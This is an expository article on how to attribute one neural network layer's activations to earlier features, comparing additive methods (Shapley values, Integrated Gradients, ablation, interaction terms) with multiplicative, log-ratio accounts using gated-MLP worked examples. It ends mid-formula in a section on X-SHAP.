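# Additive and multiplicative accounts of how one neural network layer contributes to the next

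## What a contribution between layers is, and where networks add and multiply

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Researchers who want to explain an output often work backwards through the layers. They pick a number from a late layer and ask how much of it came from each earlier number. The amount they credit to an earlier number is that number's contribution. An additive account splits a change in the later number into terms that sum to it, while a multiplicative account splits the ratio of the new value to the old one into factors. In large parts of a network, the additive account is so clearly right that hardly anyone considers the other. But modern networks also multiply the numbers they compute by one another, and it is much less clear how much of a product to credit to each factor.

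### Weights, activations and features

The numbers that a layer computes for a given input are its activations. Its weights are numbers that training sets and that then stay the same for every input. A neuron combines the two. As *Survey and Evaluation of Converging Architecture in LLMs* (2024) describes it, a neuron multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through an activation function. This is a fixed curve such as ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, write the same thing as

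aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ,  yᵢ = f(aᵢ + bᵢ)

where xⱼ is the j-th incoming activation, wᵢⱼ the weight from it to neuron i, bᵢ the bias and f the curve.

The first half of that formula is a linear layer, where the contributions are undisputed. Suppose activations of 4, 3 and 1 are multiplied by weights of 0.5, −1 and 2. The terms are 2, −3 and 2, and the total is 1. Setting the first activation to zero lowers the total by 2 whatever the other two are, so the order in which inputs are removed doesn't matter. The same holds for a baseline other than zero. If the first activation is usually 1, its contribution to the change is 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.5, again regardless of the other activations. The contributions also sum exactly to the change in the total. This property is called completeness, and most attribution methods are meant to satisfy it everywhere, not only in linear layers.

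The curve f makes the inputs' effects not quite additive, because the effect of one input on f(total) depends on what the other inputs add to the total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) noted in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that they could not treat layers containing GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, as linear. They could still explain the total just before the curve, which is a plain sum.

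A feature is any quantity inside a layer that one chooses to treat as a single unit of explanation. It can be one neuron's activation or a learned direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. Many researchers prefer learned directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge that preference in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that roughly a hundred neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, were enough to control whether it produced a singular or a plural verb, and that explanations built from neurons were about as compact as those built from learned directions.

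Whichever unit one picks, the contribution needs a formula. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) use a common one, in which the contribution of feature s to a later feature t is the activation of s times the derivative of t with respect to s. In a linear layer the derivative is the weight, so the formula gives weight times activation. In nonlinear layers the formula is an approximation, and Ding and colleagues state that they assume the outputs of features combine approximately additively.

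The last numbers a language model computes are its logits, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A higher logit means a more probable token. Researchers often try to explain the difference between two logits. Arora and colleagues, for instance, subtract the logit of the wrong verb form from that of the correct one.

### Where a transformer multiplies

Nearly all large language models are transformers or variants of them. A transformer alternates attention blocks, which move information between token positions, with MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which process each position separately. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) describes the common "Llama-style" layout, in which a normalisation step comes before each block, the MLP is a gated type called SwiGLU, and a final normalisation and a linear layer produce the logits. All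 these parts multiply activations by weights, which is compatible with an additive account because the weights are constants. An additive account runs into difficulty when the network multiplies activations by other activations, which happens in the gated MLP, attention and normalisation.

The older, ungated MLP has one linear layer, a ReLU and a second linear layer: max(xW₁, 0)W₂. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first part with a product of two linear layers:

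SwiGLU(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

Here ⊗ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and Swish(z) = z·σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) lies between 0 and 1. More recent work, such as *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026), calls the three weight matrices W_gate, W_up and W_down, and calls Swish by its other name, SiLU. For a single hidden neuron the formula comes down to

h = g × s, with g = SiLU(w_gate · x) and s = w_up · x

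The first factor is called the gate and the second the signal. By convention, the gate sets how much of the signal passes, but both are activations that depend on the same x. Shazeer also tried a "bilinear" version without the Swish, in which the two factors are interchangeable, so either could be called the gate. SwiGLU contains another product, because Swish multiplies z by σ(z).

Shazeer's results suggest that the multiplication itself improves the model. He kept the number of parameters equal by giving the gated versions a third fewer hidden neurons, and measured log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) after 524,288 training steps. The ReLU version reached 1.677, SwiGLU 1.636 and the bilinear version 1.648. The bilinear version beat ReLU even though it multiplies without applying an activation function. These were single long runs, but both gaps from ReLU are several times the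 variation of about 0.005 that he saw between shorter runs of the ReLU and bilinear models. He offered no explanation and credited the success to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that there is still little theory to explain it, and lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU.

Attention looks more like a linear layer than it is. At each position the block computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. The output at position i is a weighted sum of the values at the positions it can draw on:

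rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

Q and K hold the queries and keys, d is their length, and the softmax turns each row of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. If the Aᵢⱼ were constants, Aᵢⱼvⱼ would be an undisputed contribution. But the network recomputes Aᵢⱼ for every input from the same activations that produce the values. A token can therefore add more to the output through a larger value or a larger attention weight. Since each row sums to 1, a larger weight on one token leaves less for the others. Elhage and colleagues observe that the choice of which tokens to move information from is separable from the choice of what to move. This identifies two parts to explain, but not how to split the credit when both change.

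Some newer designs also gate attention. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply the attention output Y entry by entry by σ(XW), where X is the block's input, and describe this gate as a dynamic filter on the information in Y. In a 15-billion-parameter model, it cut perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. Adding the gate's output to Y instead gave 5.821, and they concluded that multiplicative gating is preferable. But the additive gate used SiLU while the multiplicative one used σ, which weakens the comparison. With SiLU, the multiplicative gate scored 5.822, a tie on perplexity, though it did better on three of the four benchmarks they report. Qwen3.5, a baseline in *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), uses full attention in only one of every four layers. The other three use Gated DeltaNet, another gated type of layer.

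Normalisation is the least visible of the products, because it is a division. RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich introduced, divides every entry of a vector by the vector's root mean square and multiplies by a learned constant, the gain γᵢ:

x̄ᵢ = γᵢ xᵢ / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n)

The denominator depends on every entry. Take the vector (3, 4) and a gain of 1. Its root mean square is about 3.54, so the first entry of the output is 0.85. If the second entry rises to 12, the root mean square rises to 8.75 and the first entry of the output falls to 0.34, even though the first entry of the input is still 3. A large feature can therefore shrink the effect of every other feature. Doubling the whole vector, however, leaves the output unchanged.

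### The residual stream

After all this multiplying, each block adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. With e for the token's initial vector (its embedding), and aₗ and mₗ for the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in layer l, Arora and colleagues write it as

r₀ = e,  rₗ = rₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Each block's term in the sum can be split further. Elhage and colleagues show that an attention block, which runs several attention heads in parallel, gives the same result as letting each head add its own term to the stream. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, split the MLP into SwiGLU neurons, each of which adds its activation h times its own row of W_down. So the final state of the stream is the exact sum of one term for the embedding, one for each head and one for each neuron (plus biases, if the model has any).

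The next block normalises this sum, passes it through linear layers, multiplies some of the results together and adds its output back into the sum, so sums and products alternate through the network. Multiplying out the brackets can partly rewrite this alternation. Elhage and colleagues do this for small transformers that have attention but no MLPs, and get a sum over paths from input token to logit, in which each path is a product of weight matrices and attention patterns. They leave out normalisation on the grounds that it merges into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling". But that scaling is the division by RMS(x), which varies with the activations one is trying to explain.

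In some 2026 models even the running sum is no longer plain. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a stream that is several vectors wide, with the update

X_next = B X + C F(A X)

where F is the block and the network computes A, B and C partly from X itself. Whatever earlier blocks added, the model multiplies again by input-dependent numbers at each step. Attention Residuals, a design from the Kimi team, goes further. In the formula that *Depth Memory* (2026) gives, the input to a layer is a weighted sum of all earlier layers' outputs with weights from a softmax, where the ordinary stream gives every layer the same weight. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports using a version that groups layers into blocks and computes the weights separately for each token. The exact sum holds for Llama-style models, then, and one should check before assuming it elsewhere.

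### Shares of a difference or factors of a ratio

Write y for the later activation and y₀ for its value at the baseline. An additive account with n earlier features is a set of contributions c₁, …, cₙ such that

y − y₀ = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

A multiplicative account is a set of factors f₁, …, fₙ such that

y / y₀ = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

If all the factors are positive, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum too: log(y/y₀) = log f₁ + … + log fₙ.

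Suppose a hidden neuron in a gated MLP has a gate of g = 1 and a signal of s = 2 at the baseline, so its activation is gs = 2. On the input to be explained, the gate is 3 and the signal is 8, so the activation is 24. How much of the rise from 2 to 24 is due to the gate?

An additive account gives the gate a share of the activation's increase of 22 and gives the signal the rest. A multiplicative account splits the twelvefold increase into factors of 3 for the gate, which tripled, and 4 for the signal, which quadrupled. The factors seem easy to read off, but the shares seem harder to determine because they depend on which input changes first. Raising the gate while the signal is still at 2 takes the activation from 2 to 6, a gain of 4. Raising the gate by the same amount after the signal has reached 8 takes the activation from 8 to 24, a gain of 16. The activation triples in both cases.

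That doesn't settle the question in favor of factors, because the next step multiplies the neuron's activation by a weight and adds the result to the residual stream. If the weight onto some direction in the stream is 0.5, the neuron's term in the sum rises from 1 to 12. Other neurons and heads add their own terms, and tracing the sum back to the gate requires knowing how many of those 11 units to credit to it. Knowing that the gate tripled the activation doesn't give that number.

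## What a sum that adds up must do with a product

Completeness requires the credits for the gate and the signal to add up to 22, but it doesn't determine either one. We still have to choose how to divide between them the part of the rise that requires both factors.

### Why methods ask for completeness

The requirement comes from economics, where the shares of a divided cost or profit had to add up to the total. Shapley's rule (1953) gives each participant the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the participants could join, and the popular SHAP method applies this rule to machine learning models. Integrated Gradients (2017) adapts a related cost-sharing rule. DeepLIFT (2017) compares each neuron's activation with a reference value and passes the differences backwards through the layers. All three methods impose completeness, which is known as efficiency in the literature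 on Shapley values.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives an example of what goes wrong when the credits don't have to add up to the total change. A firm buys a good abroad, so its expenditure is the amount it buys times the price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, which raises the expenditure from 4 to 90. If the firm credits each variable with its change times the derivative of expenditure with respect to that variable at the final values, the three variables get 18, 82.5 and 30. These credits total 130.5, but expenditure rose by only 86. If the firm set its departments' bonuses this way, it would blame them for 44.5 units of spending that did not occur.

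That recipe is close to the activation-times-derivative formula common for neural networks, and it fails for the same reason. Each derivative already contains the other variables' increases, so the recipe counts the joint part of the change several times. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2025) that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a contribution. A contribution of 10 then stands for 10 units of the change in output and can be compared with the contribution of a very different kind of variable.

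### Where the interaction goes

In the running example the gate rises by 2, from 1 to 3, and the signal by 6, from 2 to 8. Multiplying out the brackets gives

(1 + 2)(2 + 6) = 2 + 2·2 + 1·6 + 2·6 = 2 + 4 + 6 + 12

The first 2 is the baseline output. Raising only the gate adds 4, and raising only the signal adds 6. The remaining 12 is the interaction term, which appears only if both rise. Evaluating the product four times gives the same term without algebra: 24 with both raised, minus 6 with only the gate raised, minus 8 with only the signal raised, plus 2 with neither raised, is 12.

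So more than half of the increase belongs to neither factor alone. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) prove in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* that fourteen methods all compute weighted sums of such solo effects and interaction terms, and that the methods differ mainly in the weights. Their example is a classifier for study rooms with the output 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 otherwise. With all three objects present, the output is 5. The Shapley value splits the interaction of 2 equally, so the book gets 3⅔ and the desk and the lamp get ⅔ each. Occlusion, which removes one object at a time, gives the whole interaction to each object, so the book gets 5 and the desk and the lamp get 2 each, for a total of 9 rather than 5.

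The Shapley value averages each part's contribution over the two possible orders of the gate and the signal. The gate adds 4 if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 10. The signal adds 6 or 18, so its value is 12. The two values sum to 22, and each is the part's solo effect plus half of the interaction.

Integrated Gradients changes all the inputs together. It moves from the baseline to the actual input in a straight line, and adds up the derivative along the way:

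IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

where F is the function the network computes, x the input to explain and x′ the baseline. The derivative of gs with respect to g is s, which climbs steadily from 2 to 8. Its average is 5, so the gate gets 2 × 5 = 10. The derivative with respect to s is g, whose average is 2, so the signal gets 6 × 2 = 12. These are the Shapley values again. Sun and Sundararajan give the general formula for two factors: a factor's contribution is its own change times the average of the other factor's baseline and actual values.

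The answer depends heavily on the baseline. The gate is 3 and the signal is 8 in every row below.

| Baseline gate | Baseline signal | Credit to gate | Credit to signal | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| 0 | 2 | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 24 |

In the last row, changing either factor alone leaves the output at zero, because the other factor is still zero. The whole output is therefore interaction, and Integrated Gradients splits it equally between the two factors. It would also split the output equally if the gate were 0.1 and the signal 240. A zero baseline is a common choice inside networks, and with it the credit each factor gets in a two-factor product depends only on the product.

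The split can be unequal. For a monomial (a product of powers) in the inputs' differences from the baseline, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that Integrated Gradients gives each input a share proportional to its exponent. Their example is x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with both inputs at 2 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients credits x₁ with 100/101 of the output and x₂ with 1/101, whereas the Shapley value gives each of them half. They call the equal split naive, given the structure of the function. Deng and colleagues list the same exponent weights for DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. In the running example, the interaction written in differences from the baseline is Δg·Δs. Both exponents are 1, so each side gets 6 of the 12.

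Repeated factors occur in deep networks because an early activation can enter several products. If one layer computes ab and a later one multiplies the result by a again, the output is a²b. For a = 2 and b = 3, the output is 12. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes 8 to a and 4 to b, while the Shapley value attributes 6 to each.

### What the axioms settle

It would be reassuring if 10 and 12 were the only defensible answer. Sun and Sundararajan prove a result of this kind for multilinear functions, which are sums of products in which no variable appears twice in the same product. Besides completeness, they ask for five properties:

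- Additivity: the contributions to a sum of two functions are the sums of the contributions to each.
- Dummy: a variable that the function doesn't depend on gets nothing.
- Conditional Nonnegativity: if the function never falls when a variable rises, a rise in that variable can't earn a negative contribution.
- Affine Scale Invariance: a change of units or of zero point, as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves the contributions alone.
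- Anonymity: relabelling the variables changes nothing else.

On multilinear functions, exactly one method has all five properties, and Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both reduce to it. Additivity, Conditional Nonnegativity and a slightly stronger form of Dummy restrict the method to a weighted average over orders. In the running example, the gate's credit can then be anywhere from 4, if the gate always goes first, to 16, if it always goes last. With a zero baseline, the range is 0 to 24. Affine Scale Invariance stops the weights from varying with the values of the variables, and Anonymity makes them equal.

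The even split of the interaction therefore depends on Anonymity. Sun and Sundararajan adopt it because they see no prior reason to treat the variables differently. That seems right for the bilinear layer because its two factors are interchangeable. In a SwiGLU layer, only one factor passes through a Swish, and a researcher who thinks of the gate as a switch and the signal as content might well reject Anonymity. The other four properties would not settle whether the split should be even.

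The theorem also applies only to multilinear functions. Sun and Sundararajan show that Shapley values and Integrated Gradients always agree on a function only if it is multilinear, apart from terms that each depend on a single variable. Suppose the gate of 3 is the square of an earlier activation z = √3, and we explain the output of 24 in terms of z and the signal s, with a zero baseline. The output is now z²s, so Integrated Gradients gives 16 to z and 8 to s, where it gave 12 each to the gate and the signal. The Shapley values are still 12 and 12, because they depend only on the outputs when each variable is at its baseline or its actual value.

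However, it has a similar problem with the number of factors. If the gate is a product of two activations, and one counts them as two inputs with zero baselines, each of the three factors gets 8, so the gate's side gets 16 in total. What counts as one factor in a SwiGLU neuron is somewhat arbitrary, since Swish is itself a product, z·σ(z).

For functions in general, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that the uniqueness proof from 2017 has gaps. The proof relied on symmetry, which requires equal credit for two inputs that are interchangeable in the function and have equal values and equal baselines. Lerma and Lucas found other paths that satisfy this requirement by following the straight line whenever two inputs have equal values and equal baselines, and bending otherwise. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that four sets of axioms single out Integrated Gradients. The first adds Affine Scale Invariance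 to symmetry and considers only methods that follow a single path without backtracking. The second includes proportionality, which requires that if a function depends only on the sum of its inputs, the credit from a zero baseline is proportional to the inputs. The third includes a rule that if the output always responds at least as strongly to input j as to input i, then j must get at least as much credit per unit of change. The fourth starts from the exponent rule for monomials and extends it to other smooth functions by approximating them with polynomials.

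These proofs show what one accepts along with the method, but they don't test whether completeness was a good idea. Three of the four sets assume completeness, and the fourth implies it through the exponent rule, since the shares of each monomial sum to one. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely to exist, and concede that proportionality looks more sensible for dividing costs than for explaining models.

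### Ablations and the scores

Researchers often check a contribution by ablation, which means setting one activation back to its baseline, leaving the others at their actual values and measuring how much the output falls. Ablating the gate lowers the activation by 16, from 24 to 8, and ablating the signal lowers it by 18, from 24 to 6. These drops sum to 34, although the activation rose by only 22 from its baseline, because each ablation removes the whole interaction of 12 and the sum counts it twice.

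The scores of 10 and 12 don't match the effects of ablating each factor, which are 16 for the gate and 18 for the signal. They also don't match the effects of adding each factor alone to the baseline, which are 4 and 6. Each score is the midpoint of that factor's two effects. No pair of scores that sums to 22 can match the ablation effects, because those sum to 34. Whenever the factors interact, one has to choose between scores that add up to the total and scores that predict single ablations.

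A product and a sum can also receive the same scores. Suppose another neuron computes 5g + 2s − 7. Its activation is 5 + 4 − 7 = 2 at the baseline and 15 + 16 − 7 = 24 at the actual values. The gate contributes 10 and the signal 12, as in the product. But ablating this neuron's gate lowers its activation by 10, and ablating its signal lowers it by 12, so the two neurons respond quite differently to interventions even though their inputs, outputs and contributions are the same.

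This hardly affects rankings within a single two-factor product, because both scores fall short of the ablation effects by the same amount, here 6. But it can change the ranking of features from different places. The gate, with a score of 10 and an ablation effect of 16, ranks below a feature that adds 12 to the output when features are ranked by score, but above it when they are ranked by ablation effect. Many circuit-finding methods keep only the features with the highest scores, so the choice of measure can change which features end up in the circuit.

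Ablation effects aren't better scores for every purpose, though. Ablating the gate and the signal together lowers the activation by 22, but adding up their separate effects predicts a fall of 34, which is more than the whole activation. Arora and colleagues perform a joint ablation when they evaluate a circuit, setting everything outside it to its mean at the same time. Neither kind of score gives the right answer for that test in general, because the effect depends on which combinations of features remain.

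### An entry for the interaction

An obvious alternative is to leave the interaction undivided and report 4 for the gate, 6 for the signal and 12 for the pair. These entries still add up to 22. They also predict the results of all the experiments above, since the effect of an ablation is the sum of the entries that involve any ablated factor. For two inputs, the Shapley-Taylor index gives exactly these entries when computed for pairwise interactions.

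Financial analysts have long used such a three-part report to explain why a portfolio did better than a benchmark. It has one term for the difference in how much the managers put into each asset class, one for the difference in what each class returned, and a "slack" term for the product of the two differences. Sun and Sundararajan object that the slack term "does not yield any insight" and is only there to make the sum come out. Their own method divides it between the other two terms. But in the running example the slack term would be the largest of the three, and it shows that the two activations multiply. It is a nuisance if the goal is to divide the total between the activations, but it is the main finding if the goal is to describe the mechanism.

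Integrated Hessians, which Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduce, takes a different route to interactions. The contribution that Integrated Gradients gives to the gate is itself a function of both activations, so one can apply Integrated Gradients to it a second time and ask how much of the gate's contribution is due to the signal. For two different inputs i and j this comes to

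Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

with the second derivative taken at x′ + αβ(x − x′). All the entries together sum to the change in the output, and the entries in one input's row sum to its Integrated Gradients score.

This attributes only half of the 12 to interaction. The mixed second derivative of gs is 1 everywhere and the double integral of αβ is ¼, so the entry for gate and signal is 2 × 6 × ¼ = 3, as is the entry for signal and gate. The other half goes to the main effects, which are 10 − 3 = 7 for the gate and 12 − 3 = 9 for the signal. With a zero baseline, each factor gets a main effect of 6, even though neither has any effect on its own. The entries therefore can't replace 4, 6 and 12 for predicting an intervention.

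Interaction scores still detect effects that single-feature scores miss. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on the exclusive-or function, whose output is high when exactly one of two features is on. With both features off as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the same scores to the input with both on and the input with both off, since the output is low in each case. Their method, Integrated Hessians, shows a negative interaction when both are on. They also simulated data with ten features and twenty pairwise interactions, then removed the interactions that each method ranked highest to see how fast a retrained network's error grew. They report that Integrated Hessians did best on all five kinds of interaction they tried, including multiplication. However, the caption for the one result in the main text makes an exception for an approximate version of the Shapley interaction index,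 which was far slower.

The amount of computation required limits all such methods. A layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs, and a product of three activations has a joint effect that no table of pairs can isolate. Janizek and colleagues estimated that computing the approximate Shapley index for every pair among 500 inputs would take about 1,000 hours for 1,000 examples. Their own method scales better, but it needs second derivatives. In a ReLU network, those derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so Janizek and colleagues first replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation.

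### Negative interactions

Chang, Lee and Choi (2025) criticize completeness directly in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*. They rewrite the Shapley value as an input's solo effect plus a weighted sum of its interactions with the other inputs. If several inputs can do the same job, each makes the others less necessary, so their interactions are negative. Because completeness fixes the total, these inputs have to share credit that any one of them could have received alone.

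Their example has eight inputs that are either on or off:

f = max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈)

On its own, x₈ raises the output by 7 and x₄ raises it by 4. But when all inputs are on, the Shapley value of x₈ is 2.5 and that of x₄ is 3.25, because x₈, unlike x₄, has three near-equals. Saturation can also give a stronger input a lower Shapley value. In 10σ(7x₁ + 6x₂) + 10σ(2x₃ + 0.1x₄), either x₁ or x₂ alone drives the first sigmoid almost to its maximum. The Shapley value of x₁ is therefore only 2.51, while that of x₃, whose sigmoid x₄ barely changes, is 3.73. Chang and colleagues argue that trained networks are full of such cases, since they contain max-pooling and softmax.

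They propose to drop completeness and count only the positive interactions. This gives x₈ a score of 7 and x₄ a score of 4, which matches what most people would expect. However, the scores for all eight inputs then sum to 32, while the output is 11.

The proposal helps less for products. In the running example the interaction is positive, so the new scores are still the Shapley values, 10 and 12, and they still don't match the ablation effects. If the gate instead rises from 1 to 3 while the signal falls from 8 to 2, the activation drops from 8 to 6. Raising the gate alone would add 16, lowering the signal alone would subtract 6, and the interaction is −12. The Shapley values are 10 and −12, which correctly sum to −2. Removing the negative interaction leaves scores of 16 and −6, which sum to +10 even though the activation fell. Chang and colleagues warn that removing all negative interactions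 can mislead where a decrease in the output matters. This is the case for most hidden activations, since a later layer can use a decrease as easily as an increase.

Their case against completeness is therefore strongest for redundant inputs. When both factors raise a product, they depend on each other, and completeness hides how much removing either one would lower the product.

### Contributions of features inside the network

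Integrated Gradients originally explained outputs in terms of inputs. Applying it to features inside a network requires choosing a path, because a hidden activation can't both move in a straight line and be computed from the inputs in the usual way. Arora and colleagues describe three versions and note that they need not satisfy the original axioms. In the definitions below, y is the hidden activation, y′ is its value at the baseline and α is the position along the path.

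Conductance moves the network's inputs along a straight line, lets y change as it will, and weights each step by how much y actually moves:

∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(dy/dα) dα

IG-inputs uses the same path but averages the derivative first, and then multiplies by the total change in y:

(y − y′) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y dα

IG-activations holds the inputs fixed and moves y in a straight line from y′ to its actual value. In Arora and colleagues' formula, every other activation in the same layer also stays fixed.

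If the gate and the signal both change at a constant rate along the input path, conductance and IG-inputs again give 10 and 12. They give different results when an earlier layer curves. Suppose the endpoints stay the same and the signal still rises steadily, as 2 + 6α, but the gate rises slowly at first and then faster, as 1 + 2α².

| Version | Credit to gate | Credit to signal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
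| Conductance | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| IG-inputs | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| IG-activations | 16 | 18 | 34 |

Of the three, only conductance keeps completeness here. By the chain rule, its integrands for the gate and the signal add up to the rate at which the output changes, so the integrals add up to the whole change. This works only if every route from input to output passes through the features being counted. The neurons of one MLP block in a transformer don't meet this condition, because the residual stream also carries information past the block. One would have to count the stream as a further feature.

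The gate's conductance has risen from 10 to 12 and now exceeds the signal's, even though neither their actual values nor the multiplication has changed. This happens because the gate changes mostly late, when the signal is already large. Conductance therefore depends on the curvature of the layers below, which is a drawback for someone who wants to know how one layer contributes to the next.

IG-inputs loses 2 units because it doesn't account for this timing. Arora and colleagues consider the method a reasonable approximation of conductance when the activation changes at a roughly constant rate, and in that case its sums are also roughly right.

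The IG-activations row contains the ablation effects because integrating a derivative over y while everything else stays fixed gives the difference between the output with y and the output with y′, which is what an ablation measures. This version therefore predicts single ablations exactly, apart from numerical error, but lacks completeness. Moving all the layer's activations together in a straight line would restore completeness, and the credits would be 10 and 12 whatever the earlier layers do. Two papers that both report "Integrated Gradients on neurons" may therefore differ in whether they count the interaction once or twice.

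A similar problem arises with averages over many inputs. Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser that buys clicks on search pages and on other websites. The price per click doubled in both places, from $1 to $2 on search pages and from 1 cent to 2 cents on other websites. But the number of clicks on other websites rose from 100 to 10,000, so the average price fell from about 50 cents to 4 cents. Attribution from the averages suggests that price changes reduced spending, while attribution for each market separately shows that they increased it. By the same logic, computing a neuron's contributions for each input and then averaging them, as Arora and colleagues do, is safer than averaging the gates and signals first.

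### Products of many factors

Shapley values are generally slow to compute, because each input's score averages over every subset of the other inputs, and with d inputs there are 2ᵈ⁻¹ such subsets. For a pure product, most of this work is unnecessary. Sun and Sundararajan already gave an algorithm for this case whose running time grows with the square of the number of factors.

Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, take this further for product games, in which the value of a subset S of features is the product of one factor per feature:

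v(S) = ∏ uⱼ, over all j in S

Features outside the subset contribute a factor of 1, or, in the more general version, a baseline factor ũⱼ. To avoid going through the subsets, Mohammadi and colleagues imagine that each of the other features is present independently with probability t. Its expected factor is then (1 − t)ũⱼ + t uⱼ, and because of the independence the expected product is the product of these. Averaging over all t from 0 to 1 gives every subset exactly the weight it has in the Shapley value:

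φᵢ = (uᵢ − ũᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∏ ((1 − t)ũⱼ + t uⱼ) dt, over all j ≠ i

Integrated Gradients also computes this if the factors are treated as its inputs, as expected from the result on multilinear functions.

The integrand is a polynomial in t of degree at most d − 1. Gauss-Legendre quadrature, which integrates a function by evaluating it at a few chosen points, is exact for such a polynomial with d/2 points, rounded up. With two factors, the single point t = ½ is enough. At that point the signal, which goes from 2 to 8, is 5, and the gate, which goes from 1 to 3, is 2. The gate's contribution is its change times the signal's value, 2 × 5 = 10, and the signal's contribution is likewise 6 × 2 = 12.

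With hundreds of thousands of factors, even d/2 points are a lot. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore derive an error bound from the factors, which often shows in advance that far fewer points are enough. One of their tests uses a Cox model, a standard model of survival times that multiplies one factor per feature to get a patient's relative risk. For a model of brain tumour patients with 396,065 features, exact computation needed 198,033 points and took 311 seconds per patient on a GPU. With a permitted error of one millionth, 41 to 53 points were enough and the time fell to 0.36 seconds. The largest observed difference between the two results was 1.75 × 10⁻⁷.

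The method doesn't carry over directly to a gated layer, because the neuron's activation is not a product with one factor per earlier feature. Every earlier feature can contribute to both the gate and the signal, each of which is a sum over features before any Swish is applied. In a bilinear layer, one could expand the product of these sums into a large sum of two-factor products, which the method allows, but the Swish in SwiGLU prevents this expansion.

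Computing the scores exactly doesn't bring them any closer to the ablation results either, and the gap widens as the number of factors grows. If ten factors each rise from 1 to 2, their product rises from 1 to 1,024. By symmetry, each factor gets a tenth of the increase, 102.3. But setting any one of them back to 1 halves the product, lowering it by 512, about five times that factor's score.

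## Accounts in ratios and logarithms

In a multiplicative account, each of those ten factors contributes ×2 because each doubled. That score also matches the ablation, which halves the product.

In the running example the contributions are ×3 for the gate and ×4 for the signal, whichever of them changes first:

| Change | While the other is at baseline | While the other is at its actual value |
|---|---|---|
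| Gate, 1 to 3 | 2 → 6, or ×3 | 8 → 24, or ×3 |
| Signal, 2 to 8 | 2 → 8, or ×4 | 6 → 24, or ×4 |

The two contributions multiply to give the whole change. They also predict the result of every ablation, which no pair of additive scores could do. Ablating the gate leaves a third of the output, ablating the signal leaves a quarter, and ablating both leaves a twelfth.

The ratios are also less sensitive to the baseline. If the gate's baseline is 0.5 instead of 1, the gate's contribution becomes ×6 and the signal's stays at ×4. But the signal's Shapley value falls from 12 to 10.5, even though the signal is the same.

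For a pure product, the additive account can be calculated from the ratios and the baseline output. With a baseline output of 2, the gate's solo effect is 2 × (3 − 1) = 4, the signal's is 2 × (4 − 1) = 6, and their interaction is 2 × (3 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 12. *Cooperative product games* (Dehez, 2023) gives the general rule: relative to the baseline output, the interaction among any group of factors is the product of their ratios, each reduced by 1. Ten ratios are therefore enough to fill in all 1,023 entries in a table of interactions for ten factors. Dehez also shows that each factor's Shapley value is its own ratio minus 1, times an amount that depends only on the other factors, so the gate's additive credit depends on the signal too. If the signal had risen tenfold, the gate's Shapley value would be 22 instead of 10, but its ratio would still be 3.

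Taking logarithms turns the product of the ratios into a sum: ln 3 + ln 4 ≈ 1.099 + 1.386 = 2.485 ≈ ln 12. So the multiplicative account satisfies completeness, but for the logarithm of the output rather than the output itself.

### Shapley values of a logarithm

In most models the ratio that one input produces does depend on the other inputs, and then someone has to choose a way of averaging over the orders. Bouneder, Léo and Lachapelle (2020), in *X-SHAP*, adapt SHAP to this case. They look for contributions ψⱼ that multiply to the prediction:

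f(x) = ψ₀ × ψ₁ × … × ψₘ

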